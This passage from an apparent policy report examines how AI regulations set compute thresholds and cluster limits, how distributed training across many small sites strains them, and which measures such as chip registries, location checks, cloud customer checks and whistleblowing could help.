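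California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must publish information about the model on release and report critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

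New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the 10^26 definition of a frontier model as common to the recent state laws.

Congress has not enacted a threshold of its own. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger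 state laws.

| Law or bill | Training threshold | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | More duties for large developers | Signed, with a start date in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10^26 | More duties above set levels of AI spending | Bill, since revised |
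| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Minimum revenue for all frontier developers | Draft |

### Adding up compute across sites and stages

Suppose a developer rents 20 small sites and performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP at each. No site reaches Europe's threshold of 10^25, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is twelve times that threshold and also above California's.

Splitting a run across sites can even push a model over a threshold. A developer using ten sites needs about 1.6 times as much compute to get the same model, and the extra operations count toward the threshold. A model that would take 7 × 10^25 FLOP at one site takes 1.1 × 10^26 at ten, so SB 53 applies only if the developer splits the run.

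Adding up the stages of training is harder than adding up the sites. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Disputes could arise over whether to count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 8 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and generating attempts takes four times as much compute as adjusting the model, as it did for INTELLECT-2. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if generation counts and 5.6 × 10^25 if it doesn't, which is well below California's threshold.

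The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate training data. California's SB 53 is more open to argument on this point, because its definition names reinforcement learning but does not mention generating data. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act names only floating-point ones. This difference has had little effect so far because integer formats are uncommon in large training runs today.

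Responsibility is less clear when several parties train a model together. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold. A company that rents a hundred sites to train such a model clearly qualifies. But if a hundred independent owners each contribute 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total of 2 × 10^26 is twice the threshold, while each owner has used only a fiftieth of it. A court might have to decide whether they count as one developer. Even if they do, a volunteer network is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so the heavier duties would not apply.

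A similar problem arises when one company trains a model and another develops it further. In Europe, the second company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold.

### What a regulator would know

The European and American laws both depend mainly on developers to declare their own models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

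Self-reporting works reasonably well for a company with thousands of employees and a public product, because many people would notice a false declaration. A small team that rents chips under several names has fewer people who could expose it. Most of the frameworks CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, explains how a developer could avoid customer checks by data centers. If data centers have to verify the identity of any customer who uses enough computing power to train a regulated model, a developer could split the run among several of them and keep each part just below the published limit. Three or four facilities might be enough. Ball did not expect leading AI companies to do this, but he worried that others might.

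In the example with 20 sites, only someone who could combine the owners' records would see the whole run. Registering chip clusters could help by showing who controls the hardware.

A federal register of developers would help less. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. The register would make it easier to supervise companies that comply, but a developer hiding a training run would have to hide it from the register too.

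### How many models cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year. They then divided this total among models of different sizes, based on how developers had divided their compute in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. Their 90% intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect more new models to cross the thresholds each year than the year before.

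The forecast starts from about 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, so it implies that the number of models grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 a year. At a steady rate, there would be roughly 50 to 85 such models in December 2026. The same calculation for 10^26 FLOP, starting from two models, gives 8 to 13.

These figures are hard to check because large developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI separately projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. The 2026 figure is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast, but both are projections from similar historical data. Epoch AI also warns that its method misses more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because fewer of the models above it are famous or well documented. A public list of models above 10^25 FLOP will therefore usually be incomplete.

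The AI Act directs the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list could become the best test of the forecast, but it would include only models that companies offer in Europe.

The supply of chips would allow far more models than Kumar and Manning expect. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,950 H100e for 100 days, so 1% of the chips operating in September 2026 could complete about 560 such runs in a year. Renting the chips for one run costs about $10.5 million at today's spot price, and would cost around $4 million in 2030 if prices fall in line with the 30% annual improvement in chips. The number of models will depend on how many developers think a run of that size is worth the money.

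Small sites mainly increase the number of possible developers. In the middle scenario above, a developer with 1% of the chips at sites of up to 30 MW can pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026. It is much easier for a regulator to deal with ten models from one large company than with one model from each of ten companies it has never heard of.

### How fast compute needs fall

A fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models every year, because developers find better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model after *t* years is

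compute needed = original compute / 6^*t*

After two years, a developer needs only a thirty-sixth as much. The table also shows the result for a threefold improvement, the lower Epoch AI estimate used earlier for the limit on run length:

| Years later | Compute to match a 10^26 FLOP model, threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
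| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

With sixfold progress, the matching model drops below the European threshold after about 15 months. With threefold progress, this takes just over two years.

The difference matters a lot at small sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would take 54 days to perform 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 217 days to perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. After three years at the sixfold rate, the matching model would need slightly less compute than Covenant-72B, which volunteers and small companies trained over the internet.

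An example in Ball's essay suggests that progress can be even faster on some tasks. Eighteen months after the release of GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. Training a model of that size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, around a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. But matching a large model on a few benchmarks is easier than matching everything it can do, and small models often fall behind on less common tasks.

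The sixfold figure may also include gains from using larger models to train smaller ones, since the larger models' own training compute does not count toward the smaller models' totals. If so, a developer without access to a stronger model would improve more slowly than the average suggests. Some developers also don't know the best methods, because leading labs keep many of theirs secret.

The estimates imply that a fixed compute threshold will not correspond to the same level of capability for long. In the middle scenario, developers who use only sites with up to 1,000 H100e do not reach 10^26 FLOP until 2030, but they can reach 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. A training run of that size would be enough to match today's 10^26 FLOP models by the end of 2028 at either rate of progress.

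### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 shows that the leading companies have benefited from this progress too. Kaplan reported that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high.

According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so they are roughly comparable with the total that SB 53 uses. Anthropic may not count every operation the way a court would, but if it does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish information on release applies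 only to frontier models.

The disclosure probably changes much less in Europe. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP still used almost ten times the European threshold of 10^25. Anthropic added that many of its models had used considerably less than 10^26, so some of the smaller ones might fall below the European threshold.

The episode also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of models' size and training compute, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In his reply to backslashN, he considered a quarter of that, about 7.5 × 10^25. He now thinks Anthropic probably used half as many chips as he had assumed, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. He also cut his estimate for a large run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

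An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold, and the estimate concerned Anthropic, one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A regulator relying on outside estimates could not measure an unknown developer's computing power at 20 small sites any more accurately.

Other estimates of frontier training compute may be too high for the same reason. Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 also comes from outside the company. If it were four times too high, Grok 4 would have taken 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, and the gap between the largest training runs and what small sites can do would be a quarter as large as in the forecast above. But one company's models are weak evidence about another's, and xAI may have relied more on compute and less on efficient methods.

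Nesov also suggests that training methods available since early 2026 could cut the compute needed for a model of the same quality to about a third. If Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using those methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. A single 30 MW site could supply that in a few months.

### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation, citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control. The debate that followed included a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

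Amodei's list of dangers explains why Anthropic wants a law but does not by itself justify a particular threshold. Kaplan's figures provide a stronger argument for choosing one. A federal law with a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover nearly all the important ones.

Sacks argues that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the law would cover many developers of far less capable systems. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller competitors, so Anthropic could gain from the rules it supports.

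His hundredfold gap looks too large in light of Anthropic's disclosure. If models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can advance the frontier, some of the world's best models use less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. At the sixfold rate of progress, a developer with good methods can match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP after little more than a year.

But Sacks is right that small teams are approaching 10^25 FLOP. The Marin project, with ten full-time staff, is training a model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of that amount. If the law required every developer above the threshold to pay for an outside audit, the audit could cost a noticeable fraction of the $10.5 million spent on the training run, whereas a short notice to a regulator would cost very little. How much the threshold would hurt small developers therefore depends mainly on the duties attached to it.

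Ball wrote in his 2024 essay that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry, and lawmakers have to raise it to spare startups and other small developers. But a higher threshold misses small models that can do what only the largest could do before. He thought thresholds were acceptable for identifying the few models that the biggest companies would train over the next couple of years, but unsuitable for anything permanent.

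Ball also pointed to models that give better answers when they reason for longer. OpenAI's o1 models probably would not have met SB 1047's definition, although lawmakers had written the bill for the next generation of frontier models. Ball was independent of the AI companies at the time. He has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53.

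Developments since 2024 support both parts of his argument. The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is rising, and some frontier models turned out to have used less than 10^26. But this doesn't establish his conclusion that government should stop trying to regulate models, which depends on whether other tests work better and on how much harm a missed model could do.

*California SB 53* (2025) anticipates the second problem. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, but the bill leaves that risk to later legislation.

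### Adjustable thresholds

Lawmakers can let an agency change a threshold as technology develops. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under California's SB 1047, an agency would have issued new regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

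The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on total FLOP does well on the first two, but scattered training makes the total harder for outsiders to verify.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler, also recommends regular updates, together with other measures. But an agency first has to know what the threshold is for. To cover a steady number of leading models, it would have to raise the threshold as fast as frontier training compute grows, which is at least threefold a year. If it wanted to cover every model with a given level of capability, it would have to divide the threshold by at least three each year. With threefold changes, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would after two years be 9 × 10^26 under the first policy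 and 1.1 × 10^25 under the second, a difference of about 80-fold.

A cost limit lets developers use more compute before the rules apply as computing gets cheaper. Late versions of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the training cost more than $100 million. At today's spot price, $100 million pays for almost exactly 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. If chips improve by 30% a year, it will pay for 2.7 × 10^26 in 2030. Exempting less expensive training runs protects small developers from rules they cannot afford, but it also exempts more capable models every year.

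### Thresholds relative to the frontier

Kumar and Manning also considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a small staff could examine that many models closely, and the number would stay manageable without new legislation.

Such a rule would do little about small sites. In the middle scenario, the largest run at the end of 2026 takes 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold would be 2.6 × 10^26. A developer with 1% of the chips at small sites could train the equivalent of 1.9 × 10^26 and stay below it. By the end of 2028, the developer could train the equivalent of 6 × 10^26, but the threshold would have risen to 2.3 × 10^27. The developer's models would become more capable every year while falling further below the threshold.

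The rule could also miss some of the best models from leading companies. If one company did an inefficient run of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run. A company could lower the threshold for everyone by understating the size of its largest run, or raise it by exaggerating.

### Tests of company size

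Revenue is easier to verify than training compute, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. It also does not depend on how many sites a company uses or how efficiently it trains. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use both company size and a training threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

SB 53 measures a developer's size by revenue, so it can miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. The FRONTIER Act instead uses spending on AI development over the past 36 months, including spending by affiliates, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act* counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, even if a company spreads it over several years in its accounts. A laboratory that rented 20 small sites would have to count the rent for all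 of them.

Neither test would cover a developer that spends little. Renting the computing power for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $105 million at today's spot price, which a company with far less than $500 million in revenue could afford. Volunteers might train a large model with almost no spending by any one organization. Company size is therefore a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, though it is a good way to set the burden of a rule.

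### Tests of the model itself

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. A capability test applies equally to models trained at one site or a thousand, with 10^24 FLOP or 10^27. The AI Act already partly allows this, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

Timing is the usual difficulty, because nobody can test a finished model before training it. In November 2026, a panel of experts recommended that California require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The governor's office also proposes minimum standards for all AI companies in its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which would make a threshold less important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on legislation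 from January.

If every developer had to pay for such tests, Sacks's objection would be stronger than it is against a 10^25 threshold. Good tests also need constant replacement. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks become too easy within months or years, which is why they had to combine many of them. Regulators would have to update a capability threshold too, but mainly because the tests become too easy and less because compute gets cheaper.

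OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which developers can track during training and which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike FLOP totals, loss reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

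A regulator who does not know about a scattered training run cannot ask to test the resulting model, and a developer working in secret has no reason to volunteer it. Capability testing therefore requires a way to find developers, and a training threshold is still one of the few ways to do so before a model exists.

A low training threshold is most useful for this purpose if developers that cross it only have to file a short notice. The regulator could then choose which models to test and reserve expensive audits for large companies and for models that do well in the tests. At 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies up to about 85 notices so far and about 300 by the end of 2028. A small office could read that many notices but not audit that many models.

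## What this means for rules on clusters and chips

A regulator can look for undeclared training runs by tracking chips. Under a hardware threshold, anyone who owns a large enough cluster has duties, whether or not they train a model on it. The rule must specify which chips count as one cluster, so location matters far more than it does for a training threshold.

### The location test in Executive Order 14110

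The United States set a hardware threshold in October 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make owners report every large computing cluster, with its location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- its machines were in a single data center
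- network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second

The order's limit of 10^20 operations per second equals about 50,500 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second for each H100. The order did not specify a number format, and in 16-bit arithmetic the limit would be about 101,000 H100e. In 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, a cluster at the limit would take 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, which was the order's threshold for reporting a model.

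The two thresholds match only if developers train on very large clusters. CoreWeave's Dalton site, with about 32,000 H100e, can reach 10^26 FLOP in 60 days but is well below the cluster limit, as are other small sites. The order's rules for cloud companies had the same gap, because they covered foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations only if the cluster met the definition above.

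The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and in September proposed requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes the proposed definition, which dropped the words about a single data center and raised the required network speed to over 300 Gbit/s. The new definition might have covered several sites joined by fast private links, but not sites that train together over slower ones. The department believed that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

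President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that a government can run such a reporting system. Nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead the government.

The limit would have needed updating soon in any case. The largest AI data center in the world had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, which means few sites can have been above 50,500 then. By the end of May 2026, 32 of the 37 operating sites in Epoch AI's dataset had more than 50,000.

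### Why a treaty draft sets the limit at 16

Scher and colleagues propose a limit about 3,000 times lower. Their draft treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would keep a register of these clusters, listing the type, number and location of their chips, and update it every 90 days.

The number 16 follows from the treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In a year at 30% utilization, 16 H100e perform

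16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

A single unregistered cluster would therefore need more than three years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization, which shortens this to two years. The table uses their assumption and adds the date by which they want authorities to have registered all clusters above each size:

| Cluster size | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
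|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. The treaty text is stricter and gives countries only 120 days to find all their clusters.

The treaty also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A hobbyist with 16 H100 chips would need a week to reach that total and is unlikely to do so by accident. The 16-chip limit protects less against further training of existing models, which the treaty bans above 10^23 FLOP. One 16-chip cluster could reach that total in 73 days at 50% utilization.

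Scher and colleagues considered a limit of 8 H100e but expect enforcement to become harder as the limit falls. They think authorities can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

The draft treaty, unlike the executive order, can treat chips in different places as one cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same location, if the links between servers exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owners have networked them to work together. Many small clusters that jointly train a model therefore count as one large cluster, however far apart they are, but finding them is difficult.

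A fixed hardware limit also protects less as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cluster limit must fall at the same rate to protect as well as before. A limit starting at 16 H100e would drop below a single H100 within three years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

Some proposals for strict control of AI would allow much larger clusters. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. The second figure matches the one in the executive order, but it is a cap rather than a reporting threshold.

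### How many sites each limit would cover

Nobody has counted the sites above each limit, but the estimates for September 2026 can be used to calculate a rough number. In the middle case, small sites (up to 30 MW) held 4.3 million of the 30 million H100e in operation. The other 26 million would fill about 160 sites of the average size in Epoch AI's catalogue, and most of those would exceed the executive order's limit.

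The forecast assumes that a tenth of the computing power at small sites is at sites with at most 1,000 H100e, and a hundredth is at sites with at most 16. The number of sites then depends on their typical size, which the forecast sets at the geometric midpoint of each range. This is 5,500 H100e for small sites above 1,000 H100e and 125 H100e for sites between 16 and 1,000.

| Limit | Sites covered | H100e left outside |
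|---|---|---|
| 50,500 H100e | About 150 | Over 4 million |
| 1,000 H100e | About 900 | 430,000 |
| 16 H100e | About 4,000 | 43,000 |

A limit of 1,000 H100e would cover about 400 sites in the low case for small sites and about 2,000 in the high case. A limit of 16 H100e would cover about 1,600 to 10,000, and the upper figure could be several times higher if most small owners have only two or three servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Monitoring would therefore be a task of about the same size under a limit of 1,000 H100e and several times larger under a limit of 16.

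Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 16 H100e would cover about 3,000 more sites but only another 1.3% of the world's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A limit of 1,000 leaves out 430,000 H100e, more than 20 times what a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

How much of this computing power a single developer could use again depends on the share it can obtain. In the forecast's middle scenario, a developer with 1% of the chips outside the limit at the end of 2030 could carry out a training run of about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP if only sites above 30 MW have to register. The largest run would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with a limit of 1,000 H100e and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a limit of 16 H100e. As Rahman (2026) discusses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, clusters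 below a registration limit could together exceed some training thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

Governments could leave inspectors with far fewer sites to visit by moving chips into larger, monitored facilities. Under the draft treaty, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to house them in these facilities and use them remotely. All the clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100e would fit into about 13 sites of 30 MW. However, thousands of universities and companies would lose physical control of their machines.

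### What becomes harder when training spreads out

Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. Electricity records help only at 10,000 and above. For smaller clusters, authorities need sales records, interviews and inspections, all of which take more staff and more access to private premises.

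Finding a data center may also reveal less about training runs than it used to. When one run fills a data center, observers can estimate the run's size from the number of chips and how long they run. They can't do this from one site if the developer splits the run between several companies' data centers. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run to avoid oversight "compute structuring." They think it is much more feasible than it used to be, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also think that cloud companies would have to share information to detect it, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

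Stopping a run also becomes harder, unless one company controls all the sites. Kryś and colleagues say that if some machines dropped out of a fully decentralized network, the others could reorganize and continue.

Finished models raise a similar problem. Serving a large open model to many users still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers whose owners a regulator can contact. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A hardware limit designed to prevent large training runs would not restrict many of these clusters. Governments would also struggle to confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore argues that controls have to apply before a model is trained.

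### What stays the same

Low-communication methods change where a developer can use chips, but the splitting loss increases the number needed for a given model. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover.

The chips also come from very few factories. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. A handful of companies make the high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines that chip production requires, so a government can track new chips from the factory onward. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold.

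Ownership is also concentrated. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study rules on computing power, told Transformer in 2025 that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centers to train frontier models, even if they spread the training across several locations. The Commerce Department's estimate is similar, at no more than 15. Governments could monitor those companies through their chip purchases instead of looking for each building.

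This argument is strongest for frontier models. In 2026, a site that can reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days costs about $640 million, and a 10^25 site costs about $64 million. Many more than a dozen companies could afford sites at these prices. Transformer also predicted that the fiber connections between sites would require large, visible construction projects. That is less certain now that Google DeepMind has trained a model across regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

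Export controls apply before anyone installs the chips, so they work the same way whether the buyer wants one large site or many small ones. But according to Ansari, a government cannot use export controls alone to verify who finally uses the chips, whether a buyer has passed them on through a third country, or whether a restricted customer is renting similar chips from a cloud company. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Even the lower figure is five times the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

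### Comparing the responses

Governments have several ways to make up for what dispersal hides:

| Response | What it reveals | Main cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cluster limits | Smaller clusters, if owners report them or inspectors find them | Thousands more sites to register and inspect | Universities and small companies |
| Memory limits | Clusters able to hold large models | Registration of many servers that only run models | Businesses that run models on their own machines |
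| Chip registries and location checks | Where chips are, but not what they do | Record-keeping and possible security flaws | Chip makers, exporters and owners |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips and for how many hours | Less privacy, and data sharing between competitors | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Whistleblowing | What people inside a project know | Legal protection and perhaps rewards | Developers with something to hide |

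Barnett thinks a memory limit for unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training. Such a limit restricts the size of the model when every site has to hold a complete copy. The draft treaty already has a memory limit, under which a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is the memory of 16 H100 chips, and it is enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters.

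A memory limit also affects people who run models but never train them. Barnett estimates that the files of the best open models are about 1,000 gigabytes, so a server that runs one of them comes close to the limit. A standard server with eight Nvidia B300 chips exceeds both the memory limit and the limit of 16 H100e. If a memory limit failed, Barnett would consider a lower cluster limit, though it would require more intrusive searches. He also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but doubts that this would work against a capable opponent.

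A chip registry covers small and large sites equally because it tracks chips rather than buildings. Even if it starts with only new chips, it can cover most of the world's computing power within a few years. On the middle supply path, a worldwide registry that started in January 2027 would include about half of all AI chips ever sold, measured in H100e, by the end of 2027 and 92% by the end of 2030. It would still miss the 53 million H100e sold before 2027, except for any that their owners registered or stopped using.

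The United States is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make chip companies verify the location of exported chips. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that companies could choose the method, including on-site inspections. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place named in its export license. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which quotes an NBC News report, describes a letter of support from six companies that track international shipments and might gain business from the law. Chip industry groups oppose the bill.

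One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it responds to a signal from a known location. Because the signal can't travel faster than light does in fiber, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. This can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but usually not which building it is in. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Nellis and Martina) reports that Nvidia has built its own location software.

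The main dispute is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale and could give attackers a way in. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption project from the 1990s that failed after a researcher found a major flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, replies that the bill does not require kill switches or any mechanism that stops a chip from working in certain places. This may not reassure foreign buyers. Nellis and Martina report that China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

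Even perfect location data for exported chips would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would not show whether a chip was training a model. A meter built into each chip could count its operations at any site. Ansari judges that such meters still need research. He cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to put enough of them into use. If work began now, enough meters would be in use sometime between 2032 and 2034.

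Cloud companies, by contrast, already record most of what a regulator would need for customer checks, because they bill by chip type and hours. At 30% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, takes about 4.7 million H100e-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer would trigger a warning at a tenth of the European threshold after spending about $1 million at today's spot price. Many ordinary customers spend that much, so a warning could only be a reason to ask questions.

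Software can help narrow the list. In one set of tests, classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the tests used cooperative systems, and accuracy falls when a run uses several cloud companies. Customer checks also don't cover developers who own their chips.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowing as equally useful for clusters of 16 and 100,000 H100e. They consider it very useful for checking on other countries and somewhat useful at home. A secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom may report it. Whistleblowing is a weaker safeguard against a small team, and a government cannot rely on someone coming forward. But protecting whistleblowers costs little and places no duties on ordinary chip owners.

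### The case against governing computing

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech who studies internet policy, argues that such measures cannot stay limited to AI. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) describes AI as one use of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Controlling AI would therefore mean controlling nearly all forms of computing, he argues, which would seriously harm free expression, competition and the development of new uses. He calls this "total control of distributed computing" in *It's Just Distributed Computing* and prefers rules for particular uses of machine learning.

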